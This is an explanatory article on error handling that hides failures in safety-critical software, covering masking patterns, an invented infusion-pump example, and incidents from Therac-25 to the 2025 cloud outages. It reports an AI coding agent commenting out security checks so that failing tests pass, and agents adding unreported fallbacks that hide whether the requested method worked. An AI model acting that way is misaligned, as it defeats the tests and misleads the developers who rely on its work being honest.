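# Failure-Masking Error Handling in AI-Written Code for Safety-Critical Software

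## What failure-masking code is and how it can cause harm

Failure-masking code handles an error in a way that hides it from the caller (the part of the program that asked for the work), the operator and any monitor. The program keeps running and its output looks normal. Human programmers have always written some code like this. Interest in it has grown because AI coding assistants, including those that edit files and run tests on their own, also produce it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-authored changes to real software projects, counted 41,374 cases of one common pattern.

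A masked failure in safety-critical software can injure someone, while in an online shop it might lose an order. Medical software is safety-critical when its failure could kill or seriously hurt a patient, as with a pacemaker or an infusion pump. Car software is safety-critical when its malfunction could cause a crash or remove protection during one, as with the code behind brakes, steering and airbags. In infrastructure, safety-critical software controls or protects systems such as power plants, water treatment and railway signals, where a failure could endanger the public or severely damage property or the environment.

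### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers usually take their strict definitions of *failure*, *error* and *fault* from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a cable to a car's wheel-speed sensor has worn through. The worn cable is the fault, the wrong speed value in memory is the error, and the brakes releasing at the wrong moment is the failure.

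A fault may never cause a failure. It can lie dormant for years, or the program may overwrite a wrong value before anything uses it. A failure can also spread, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate *detected* errors, which a message or signal indicates, from *latent* errors, which are present without one. They similarly divide failures into those that come with a warning to the user and those that do not. Most masking code begins with a detected error and makes it latent again. For example, a sensor library signals an error, the handler discards the signal, and a bad value stays in memory with nothing marking it as bad.

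The similar term "fault masking" is older and describes an accepted technique for keeping a service correct despite a fault. For example, three computers calculate the same result, and a vote overrules the one that disagrees. This has a known danger, because masking can hide "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". Two of the three computers might fail before anyone finds out about the first. Practical designs therefore usually detect the fault as well as outvoting it. Failure masking is worse because the program has no spare correct answer to use instead.

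### How programs report errors

Languages such as Python, Java and C++ report most errors through *exceptions*. When an operation cannot finish, it raises an exception, and the rest of its block does not run. The exception passes up the chain of callers until it reaches a handler for its type, called a `catch` block in Java and C++ and an `except` block in Python. The handler runs and the program continues from there. If no handler matches, the program stops with an error message. A handler also covers every function called, directly or indirectly, from the block it protects, as the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* shows. A few lines near the top of the call chain can therefore determine how the program handles errors from thousands of lines of code below.

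Much embedded software is written in C, which has no exceptions. A C function reports an error through its return value, such as a null pointer or −1, which the caller has to recognise as an error code. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes a coding standard for C, calls it a dangerous practice to assume that such calls succeed. Some error codes are easy to mistake for data. For example, `strtod`, which converts text to a decimal number, can report an error by returning 0 and setting a separate variable. A caller that checks only the return value can't distinguish this 0 from a valid result.

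An unhandled exception stops the program, so a programmer has to write extra code to mask it. A programmer can mask an error code just by not checking it, because the program then carries on.

### Five forms of masking

A *broad catch* is a handler that accepts every kind of error, including kinds its author did not foresee.

```python
try:
    exchange_data()
except Exception as e:
    log.error("exchange failed: %s", e)
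```

This code may cause trouble long after someone writes it. MITRE's *CWE-396*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a handler of this kind that replaced separate handlers for three named errors. If the function later raises a fourth kind of error that needs different treatment, the compiler no longer flags it. The handler also catches programming mistakes, such as using a null pointer, along with the network errors it was meant for.

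A broad catch does not have to mask failures. The Python documentation recommends catching specific exception types where possible, but its usual pattern for a catch-all is to log the exception and then raise it again, so the caller can still handle it. Logging alone is a weaker safeguard because it prevents masking only if a person or monitoring program checks the log in time to act.

With a *swallowed error*, the program catches or receives an error and then neither acts on it nor passes it on. The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code from workplaces, published an AI-written example whose core comes down to this:

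```python
try:
    raise ValueError("Missing requirement")
except ValueError:
    pass
```

The code raises an error, catches it on the next line and does nothing (`pass` is Python's empty statement). The site guesses that somebody told the model to raise an error if the field was missing. A line just above wrote to the log, but the calling code continued with an invalid object. None of this developer's code made it into the product.

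People write failure-masking code too. MITRE's *CWE-390* includes a Java function that reads a file and has an empty error handler which, according to its comment, exists only to make the code compile. When the read fails, the function returns nothing, and the caller cannot find out why. Python code can swallow an error even without an `except` block, because a `return` inside a `finally` clause, which is meant for clean-up, discards any exception still propagating.

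The C counterpart is the *ignored return code*. SEI gives an example in which a program moves to a position in a file and then reads from it:

```c
fseek(file, offset, SEEK_SET);
return fread(buf, 1, nbytes, file);
```

If the move fails, `fseek` returns a nonzero value, which this code ignores. The read then succeeds from the wrong place, and the caller gets real data that belongs to something else. SEI's repair tests the result of `fseek` and returns 0 if the move failed, so the caller can check for the failure. C does little to prevent this mistake because it silently discards any return value that a program does not use. SEI asks programmers who ignore a return value deliberately to write `(void)` in front of the call, so that a reviewer can tell the decision from an oversight.

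A *plausible default* is an invented or stale value that stands in for a missing one and looks like real data. It turns up in ordinary teaching material, here in OpenMV's *Handling errors*, from the documentation of a small programmable camera:

```python
try:
    n = int(input_text)
except ValueError:
    n = 0
```

The handler is specific and the code is tidy, but whether it is safe depends on what `n` represents. A zero for the number of photographs to take does little harm, whereas a zero for a patient's drug allergies, or for the distance to the car ahead, is false information. Even recommended fixes can substitute a number for a failure. In MITRE's *CWE-1069*, the entry on empty handlers, the corrected code for a division by zero logs a message and sets the result to −1. That is better than an empty block, and −1 does stand out if the quantity can never be negative, but it still enters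 the next calculation as an ordinary number.

A *silent fallback* swaps in a simpler method, or substitute data, without reporting the switch.

```python
try:
    limit = speed_limit_from_camera()
except CameraError:
    limit = speed_limit_from_stored_map()
```

An old map is often a reasonable backup for a camera, but the code doesn't warn the driver or any other software that uses `limit` that the displayed limit may be two years out of date.

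Real code mixes these forms. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI-written code, gives the example of a function that tries to save data, catches every exception, logs a warning and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save worked. The plausible default here is the success message. In a contrasting version, a failed save raises an error and only a successful one returns "ok". The two versions behave identically when saving works, so a test of the normal case cannot distinguish them. Parris calls the property missing from the first version *failure truthfulness*, meaning that a system's output should match whether it has internally succeeded or failed.

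A related case involves no handler at all. Somebody, or some AI assistant, removes the check that was reporting the problem.

```python
# if dose > MAX_DOSE:
#     raise DoseLimitError(dose)
```

The `#` marks turn both lines into comments, which do not run, so the program no longer stops. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects 547 confirmed incidents from users' reports about AI coding tools. In one, which the paper uses as an example of silent degradation, an agent got past failing tests by commenting out security logic. When code swallows an error, the error is at least raised first, and a search for empty handlers may find where it was swallowed. After a deletion, there may be nothing left in the current code to search for.

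### Stopping, continuing and degrading

Safety engineers have several ways to handle an error that software cannot repair. A *fail-safe* system moves to a state that causes no harm, which often means stopping. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing its essential function because stopping would be dangerous, as it would for the steering of a car at speed. A *degraded mode* is a reduced way of operating that engineers have designed and tested in advance, and that the system signals to its operator. For example, a car may limit its engine power and light a warning lamp.

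Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that neither ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, nor SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defined the terms "fail-safe" or "fail-operational". Some researchers expect a fail-operational system to keep its full function after a fault, while others expect it to keep only enough to reach a safe state.

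Their survey cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who holds that the safe state is a property of the thing being controlled, not of the computer. A train controller that shuts down cleanly achieves little if the train is still moving. The survey also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's position that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. A handler that catches every error cannot meet that condition, because its author never listed the errors.

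A silent fallback can closely resemble a degraded mode and may even run the same backup method, but it always lacks the signal, and often lacks the advance design and testing too. Without a signal, nobody can apply the other criteria for an acceptable fallback, such as a limit on how long it may last.

### Illustration: an infusion pump with a lost sensor

An infusion pump delivers fluid, usually containing a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed alarm failure, over-infusion and under-infusion among the problems most often reported with these devices. Some manufacturers reported the problem as "unknown" because they could not identify what had gone wrong, but later analyses traced many of those cases to the pump's design. The FDA does not say how many of them, if any, involved masked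 errors.

The pump in the following example and its numbers are invented. The code is in Python for readability, though real pumps more often run C or C++. The prescribed rate is 5.0 millilitres per hour. Once a second, the software reads a flow sensor and adjusts the motor slightly to bring the flow closer to that rate.

```python
def read_flow():
    global last_flow
    try:
        last_flow = sensor.read(timeout=0.2)
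    except Exception:
        pass
    return last_flow

def control_step():                 # runs once a second
    flow = read_flow()
    motor.change_rate(0.1 * (target - flow))
    check_flow_alarm(flow)          # sounds outside 4.5 to 5.5 ml/h
    watchdog.reset()
```

The watchdog is a timer that sounds an alarm if the software hangs and stops resetting it. Now a connector works loose just after the sensor reports 4.8.

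1. The sensor does not answer within 0.2 seconds. The loose connector is the fault, and the sensor's silence is a failure of that component.
2. The sensor library raises a timeout exception. At this point the software has detected the error.
3. The broad catch accepts the exception and `pass` discards it. The function returns 4.8, the last reading, which is now a plausible default. The error has become latent.
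4. The controller computes a shortfall of 0.2 and raises the rate by a tenth of that, 0.02 ml/h. A second later it gets 4.8 again and adds another 0.02. With a live sensor these corrections would shrink as the flow approached the target. With a frozen one they never do.
5. After about 35 seconds the true flow passes 5.5, the alarm limit. The alarm check still receives 4.8, so no alarm sounds. The loop has not hung, so the watchdog stays quiet as well. A nurse who looks at the display finds 4.8.
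6. After ten minutes the corrections add up to 12 ml/h. The pump is delivering 16.8 ml/h, more than three times the prescribed rate, and the patient has received about 1.8 ml instead of 0.83. If the drug is a strong opioid, the first warning may be that the patient's breathing slows.

A slightly different accident could cause the opposite harm. If the last reading had been exactly 5.0, the controller would not have adjusted the motor, and a blocked tube could then have stopped the flow while the display still showed 5.0.

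The repair lets the timeout reach code that can do something about it.

```python
def control_step():
    try:
        flow = sensor.read(timeout=0.2)
    except SensorTimeout:
        alarm.sound("Flow sensor lost: rate not measured")
        start_fixed_rate_mode()
        return
    motor.change_rate(0.1 * (target - flow))
    check_flow_alarm(flow)
    watchdog.reset()
```

In this version, the first missed reading sounds an alarm and starts a degraded mode that the designers specified beforehand. The motor runs at its calibrated setting for 5 ml/h with no further corrections, the display shows that the pump is no longer measuring the flow, and a separate routine takes over the watchdog. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the pump stops and the alarm continues. For a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing, so the designers might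 choose to keep the pump running.

The new handler catches only `SensorTimeout`. Any other error, such as one caused by a bug in the sensor library, passes up to the calling code. A broad catch is appropriate at the top level of the program, where it should stop the motor and sound the alarm. If that handler also fails, the software stops resetting the watchdog, so the alarm still sounds.

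## The case for software that fails visibly

The repaired infusion pump sounds an alarm at the first missed reading. Many programmers think nearly all software should likewise stop an operation that goes wrong and make the failure obvious, which they call failing fast. In *Fail Fast* (2004), the software developer Jim Shore objects to the common advice that programs should work around errors automatically. He argues that software written that way fails later in mysterious ways, while software that fails immediately and visibly is more robust and has fewer defects.

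Stopping more often makes software more robust because it makes bugs easier to find and fix. When an unhandled exception stops a program, the error message shows the line that raised it and the chain of calls that led there. With luck, this happens during a test, and a developer takes a few minutes to fix the bug before it reaches users. A masked error leaves no such message, and the wrong value passes into other calculations. Someone may notice a strange result only weeks later, in a different part of the program, and have no reason to suspect the code that caused it.

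In safety-critical software, discarding an error signal has a worse effect, because one handler that does so can disable several safeguards at once without damaging any of them. The faulty pump's flow alarm and display both worked, but they received a stale reading. Many safety mechanisms similarly depend on accurate reports from other components. A backup computer takes over when the main one signals a fault, and a technician replaces a part because it keeps producing error codes.

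Failing visibly also matters in large programs because they consist of layers that call one another. In *Fail Fast, Fail Often*, the Cooperative Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame argues that each layer should define when it has failed and then feel free to fail. For a function that copies a file between computers, the lab considers retrying for an hour before giving up exactly the wrong approach. The function's caller may have the location of a second copy, or only a minute to spare, but it can't act on that information while the function is quietly retrying.

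On this view, software must report a failure to a person or program that can act on it, but the whole machine doesn't have to stop. The repaired pump kept delivering the drug in a degraded mode.

### Not knowing which method ran

The argument now also applies to code written by AI assistants. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes using an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic. One suitable technique is the Louvain method, which finds clusters of closely linked items. He writes that an agent given this task will usually also build a simpler fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case Louvain fails. The developer sees groups either way and may not know whether the Louvain method is working.

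Goedecke reports the same habit in other tasks. If a program's request to an AI model fails, the agent's code will probably return a prewritten response. If the agent is collecting data from an outside service, it may fill in missing data with placeholders. When it builds a sophisticated spam detector, it adds a basic keyword check as a fallback.

He finds this merely annoying in changes to an existing product, because a developer can remove the fallbacks before submitting the code. It does more damage when someone is trying out a new idea. Developers seldom read experimental code line by line; they run it, measure the result and adjust. Suppose a team is testing a new way to detect irregular heartbeats, and the new method crashes on a third of the recordings. If the code silently falls back to an older method, the team gets a respectable accuracy score for a mixture of the two methods, and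 may choose the new one because of it. Without the fallback, the team would have seen the problem at the first crash.

Goedecke describes his own experience with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and gives no counts. He guesses that the habit is a by-product of training. His point about testing holds whatever the cause and however rare the habit is.

### Error handling in five distributed systems

Most evidence about masked failures comes from human-written code. AI assistants played no part in the software failures described in the rest of this section, so these cases can show what bad error handling does, but not how often AI produces it.

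Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, traced the causes of 198 failures sampled at random from serious problems that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Two inspectors separately studied the bug report, logs, source code and eventual fix for each failure, then agreed on what had happened. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

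Of the failures studied, 48 counted as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 44 of these (92%), the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but the error-handling code dealt with it incorrectly. Bad error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

| Role of error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
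|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Caught too many kinds of error and shut down the whole cluster | 8% |
| Had a "TODO" or "FIXME" note in the handler | 2% |
| Made another mistake that simply running the handler in a test would expose | 23% |
| Made a more complex mistake | 34% |
| Was not at fault | 8% |

One ignored error destroyed data in HBase, a database that splits a section of a table in two when it grows too large. The program had already removed its record of the old section when the split failed. The code amounted to this:

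```java
try {
    split(..);
} catch (Exception ex) {
    LOG.error("split failed..");
}
```

The program logged the error and kept running, even though the old section was gone and the new ones had never been created. Developers had logged the error in all but one of the cases where they ignored it, and logging did not prevent the damage. Reproducing a typical failure generated 824 log messages, which a person would have had to search.

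Some developers had ignored errors because they thought the errors could never happen. An empty HBase handler had the comment "Will never happen", but an unusually large number could trigger the error, and ignoring it could have lost data. Yuan and colleagues also found five empty handlers in their own checking tool that they had written only to make the code compile.

The 8% in the table's second row complicate the case for failing fast, because those handlers did harm by stopping too much. In HDFS, a storage system, developers wanted servers to shut down if they were running the wrong software version. But the handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the central computer caused a highly visible failure by shutting down every storage server in the cluster. The fix was to retry the operation, as it was for the failed split in HBase. Both examples support noticing an error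 and responding to it, but stopping was not the right response in either.

Cassandra's developers mostly let exceptions pass up to the top of the call chain, much as the fail-fast view recommends. Only 2 of Cassandra's 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. But Cassandra also has no central computer whose loss could bring down the rest, and that alone might explain the difference.

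The study has limits as evidence about safety. It examined systems that served data. A masked error in an infusion pump would produce an incorrect result, but that was the main symptom in only one of the 48 catastrophic failures. The study also started from failures, so it can't show how often a program ignored an error without harm.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs one in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software was already setting up the machine, and one part of it missed the correction, so some settings were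 right for X-rays and others for electrons. The software apparently had no check for such a mismatch, and the screen showed "beam ready".

The operator started the treatment. The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, though she had requested 202. The beam had been so intense that it overwhelmed the radiation sensors, which gave a low reading. The software treated the event as a minor pause, so she could resume by pressing one key, and she did. Later simulations estimated that the patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident, the same fault gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

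Operators routinely pressed that key. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, describes how some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days, all apparently underdoses. The operator in one of the overdose accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions.

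The Therac-25 did stop and display an error, so a simple fail-fast rule is not enough. Visible failures protect people only if they are clear enough and rare enough to be taken seriously. The machine did mask a different problem by substituting a plausible value. An FDA memo noted that if the operator entered a very low dose, the system would "default to a phantom table value unbeknownst to the operator". Leveson and Turner do not link this default to any of the accidents, but the FDA required the manufacturer to correct it.

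An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug that was behind the Tyler deaths, but its independent electrical circuits prevented the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses. At the University of Chicago this could happen three times a week when a new class of students was learning to use the machine. Failing visibly kept patients safe there, but it didn't lead anyone to the bug. The fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and a physicist worked out why only after he heard about the Therac-25.

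Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" and warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single software error. They put more weight on a design that relied on software for safety, with no independent check that the software was working. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

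### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. That afternoon, three high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had touched overgrown trees and shut down. The operators in its control room did not see this happening because their alarm software had already failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence:

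- **14:14:** The alarm program stalls. FirstEnergy has nothing that would raise an alarm about the alarm system itself.
- **14:41:** The server running the program fails. A backup server takes over automatically and receives the program in its stalled state.
- **14:54:** The backup fails too. Both servers page the IT staff, who do not tell the control room.
- **15:05:** The first of the three lines fails.
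- **15:08:** The IT staff finish restarting the main server. Its diagnostics show every expected process running, so they believe they have fixed the problem. The alarm program is still frozen.
- **15:32 and 15:41:** The other two lines fail.
- **15:42:** An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working.

For much of this time, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly shut off, an operator dismissed the information because his own system didn't show it. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while the servers were down, with their pens drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

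A timing bug caused the alarm failure. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes changed the same data at the same time, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Investigators took about eight weeks to find the bug, and the manufacturer, GE Energy, said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. The program never detected an error that it could have reported, so there was nothing for an empty handler to hide, and stricter rules about exceptions would not have helped much. A separate program that expected a regular signal from the alarm software might have detected the failure.

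GE (2004) disputed that its software had caused the blackout, pointing out that operators still had access to accurate information. The Task Force also found that the rest of the system generally kept collecting valid data. But to use it, the operators would have had to search many separate displays by hand, and they didn't know they needed to. The investigators placed most of the blame on FirstEnergy, for poor communication and training as well as the trees. The server crashes also weaken the simple fail-fast argument, because the people who saw them did not tell the control room.

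### Toyota's throttle software

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed at a highway exit in Oklahoma, killing one woman and seriously injuring another. The plaintiffs blamed the car's electronic throttle, which controls engine power. Hundreds of people had brought similar claims, but according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Toyota Case* (2013), the jury in this case was the first to hear extensive testimony from embedded software experts.

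One of the plaintiffs' experts, Michael Barr, had worked on Toyota's source code with a team for about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, describes an engine computer that ran 24 small programs called tasks. "Task X", whose real name the court kept confidential, calculated how far to open the throttle. If corrupted memory killed Task X, a separate task would keep driving the throttle motor, possibly using the last command from Task X. Pressing or releasing the accelerator would then have no effect. The stale command would act as a plausible default, much like the frozen reading in the infusion pump.

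Barr argued that the car's safeguards would often miss the death of a task. Task X contained all five fail-safe modes and the code behind most of the diagnostic trouble codes, which mechanics read after a fault. The watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. It also "explicitly ignores and discards most operating system error codes", which breaks a rule of MISRA C, a coding standard that the car industry uses. In vehicle tests, the deaths of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected at least once, and one car accelerated for 30 seconds without a fail-safe activating. The tests show what could happen if a task died, but they do not show that one died in Oklahoma.

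The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million for each victim, according to an account by Barr that Benjaminson (2014) reposted. Toyota then settled the case.

Government investigators had earlier reached a different conclusion. For NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the same model year and found nothing that would start a malfunction that opened the throttle and left no trouble code. They also found that complaints across Toyota's models rose with publicity but not with the introduction of electronic throttles. They judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large accelerations reported by drivers, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended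 Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, the US Transportation Secretary went further and said there was no electronic cause, "Period." The Department of Transportation pointed instead to accelerator pedals that stuck or became trapped.

Barr answered that NASA had relied on incorrect information. For example, NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware protection against corruption, which he said it lacked. He had also reviewed software that NASA never received, which ran on a second chip that monitored the main processor. His review therefore covered more of the system than NASA's did, but he was working for one side in a lawsuit.

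Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. He said this was partly because Toyota's software kept no log of such errors, so restarting the car erased the evidence. If he was right about that, the missing log also hurt Toyota, because a record showing that every task was running at the time of the crash would have been strong evidence in its defence.

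## The case for software that keeps running

A driver can usually coast to the side of the road if the car's engine computer shuts down, but can't steer there if an electronic steering system shuts down at speed. A ventilator that stops leaves its patient without air, and a grid controller that stops can cut the power to a hospital. People who build such systems argue that tolerating errors is part of their duty, because stopping can kill someone.

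They also argue more generally that all large programs contain undiscovered bugs, and that when one of them raises an exception, most of the program usually still works. Stopping the whole program shuts down the working parts too. A spare computer doesn't help much if it runs the same software, because the input that triggers a bug in one will trigger it in the other.

Regulators accept much of this. In guidance on medical devices that automatically adjust treatment based on a patient's readings, the FDA wrote that some may need to detect sensor faults and "revert to back up sensors or fallback modes", according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

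Stopping one part of a system can be safe if another part carries on. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a purely electronic steering system with two motors. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism stops it from applying any force to the steering. If motor B can supply all the force that steering normally needs, the system is fail-operational. If B can supply only some of it, the car still steers, but less well. Stolte and colleagues call such a system "fail-degraded".

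Engineers call this planned loss of performance *graceful degradation*. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) argues that designs that stop or go silent after a fault are no longer sufficient for new automotive systems. It proposes restarting failed critical programs on computing resources taken from less important ones, which reduces the need for spare hardware. For example, a car might shut down its entertainment system to keep its steering working.

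### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the calculation of a number the rocket no longer needed.

Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's motion and its attitude (the direction it was pointing). Both also ran a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it to keep running in case of a late hold in the countdown. One of its results depended on horizontal velocity, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The software tried to convert this result from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767.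 The result was too large, so the conversion raised an exception.

The code had no handler for this error. The specification required the units to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the rest of the rocket, storing the details in memory and shutting down the processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

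The specification closely resembled fail-fast advice, and it made sense for the random hardware failures its designers had in mind, such as a broken chip, where a healthy spare can take over. A software bug affects both units, so the rule switched off two units whose equipment was working properly.

According to the board, the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. Restarting them was not feasible, because a unit cannot easily recalculate attitude in mid-flight. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending "best effort data". It also wanted engineers to switch off the alignment routine at lift-off, devise backups, and consider confining each exception to the task that raised it. It thought engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

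This accident suggests that masking an error isn't always worse than stopping. Nothing in flight depended on the alignment result, so even an empty handler around that one conversion would probably have saved the rocket. But the same handler could have destroyed the rocket if the converted value had been used for guidance.

"Best effort data" also needs to be marked as old when it is old, a qualification the board did not spell out. If a unit really does lose its measurements and keeps sending the last one unmarked, the main computer would be relying on a frozen reading, as the infusion pump did in the earlier example. The board asked for more data to reach the ground when a component fails, which helps investigators but not the computer flying the rocket.

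The board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the bug. A shutdown during that test would have been useful because it would have led engineers to the faulty conversion without risking the rocket. The arguments for crashing and for continuing often concern different stages, testing and use respectively.

### Two outages in 2025

Two internet companies had large outages in 2025 because their software stopped when it received bad data. Neither company reported injuries or attributed the faulty code to an AI assistant.

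Google's outage on 12 June began in Service Control, which checks whether each outside request has permission and is within the customer's quota. Google (2025) listed Gmail, Google Drive and dozens of cloud products among the affected services, including one for healthcare. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's full incident report, explains the cause. Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier, but the code never ran during its gradual rollout because no policy yet triggered it. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. The new code followed a null pointer, a reference to nothing, and had no error handling for it. Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

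Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes, which supports the claim that crashes make bugs easy to find. Recovery took longer, and in one large region it took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The crash also disabled some of the systems that warn people of an outage. Google's status page was down, so the company posted its first report about an hour late, and some customers lost the monitoring systems they ran on Google Cloud.

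Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had its outage on 18 November. Cloudflare (2025) describes a file that its bot-detection software reloads every few minutes. The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program. After a change to database permissions, duplicate entries more than doubled the length of the list. The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. In simplified form, the code that failed did this:

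```rust
let features = load_features(file).unwrap();
```

In the Rust language, `unwrap` extracts the result of an operation, or stops the running thread with a "panic" if the operation returned an error. Visitors to many websites saw error pages until engineers restored an earlier version of the file about three hours later.

The cause of this highly visible failure was not obvious. For a while the database sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. It took them about two hours to be confident that the file was the cause. The panic message showed only that `unwrap` had encountered an error.

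Cloudflare was also running an older version of the same proxy, the software that passes traffic along, and both versions received the same bad file. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing, but those who used them to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Cloudflare judged the older version's failure less harmful and moved two of its services onto that version during the outage.

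### What the companies changed

Google promised to isolate the functions of Service Control and make them *fail open*, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. It also promised to spread data changes gradually, to put new code in critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and to make programs wait a random, increasingly long time before each retry. Google did not list returning to a known-good configuration among these changes.

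Cloudflare moved to known-good defaults. A second outage occurred on 5 December, when older code tried to use an object that did not exist. Cloudflare (2025) then said its software would log a corrupt configuration file and either return to a known-good state or pass traffic without a bot score. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) said that the bot software should have had "a sane set of validated defaults" instead of panicking, and that the core proxy should have let traffic through when the bot software failed.

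By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished this work. Its systems now use the last known-good configuration where they can, which the company calls "fail stale". Where they can't, engineers have decided case by case whether the system should fail open or *fail closed*, which blocks traffic. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, with automatic checks that can reverse them. Cloudflare has also banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI code reviewers enforce the ban.

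Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the choice between failing open, which keeps traffic moving, and failing closed as a trade-off between reliability and security. A quota check that fails open may let some customers use more than they paid for, but a permission check that fails open may let a stranger read someone's medical records.

### Where the two views meet

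Both sides want an error to reach something that can respond to it. Neither would defend the frozen infusion pump, and advocates of failing fast accept a degraded mode like the repaired pump's. The Ariane board wanted engineers to identify critical software in detail and plan for its failure, which is very different from catching every exception without a plan for what happens next.

They still disagree about errors that nobody planned for. When one occurs, the program cannot determine how much of its data is wrong. For a ventilator, continuing is often less risky than stopping. For a radiation machine such as the Therac-25, stopping the beam is almost always better, because a late treatment does less harm than a massive overdose. The right choice depends on the machine and what it is doing at the time.

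For errors that engineers can foresee, the FDA has a rule that shows what a planned response involves. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that take commands from other devices, such as an automated dosing system. When the connection fails, the pump must maintain safe therapy, for example by returning to a safe rate programmed in advance. Together with the failures above, the rule suggests five tests that separate an acceptable fallback from masking:

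1. The fallback has a named trigger, such as "no sensor reading for 20 minutes". Ariane's shutdown rule covered every exception, so it treated a bug in a leftover routine like a dead processor.
2. A hazard analysis justifies the substitute value. This is a systematic study of how a system could hurt people and what will prevent each harm. The FDA requires manufacturers to show that they have controlled every hazard and validated every control.
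3. An operator or a monitoring program receives a signal. The FDA also requires a stored record of malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
4. The fallback has a time limit. The infusion pump's frozen reading was harmless for a few seconds, but not for ten minutes.
5. A test forces the fallback to run. Google's new quota check had never run before the day it crashed. The FDA requires tests of what the pump does both during a lost connection and after the connection returns.

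### One fallback that passes and one that fails

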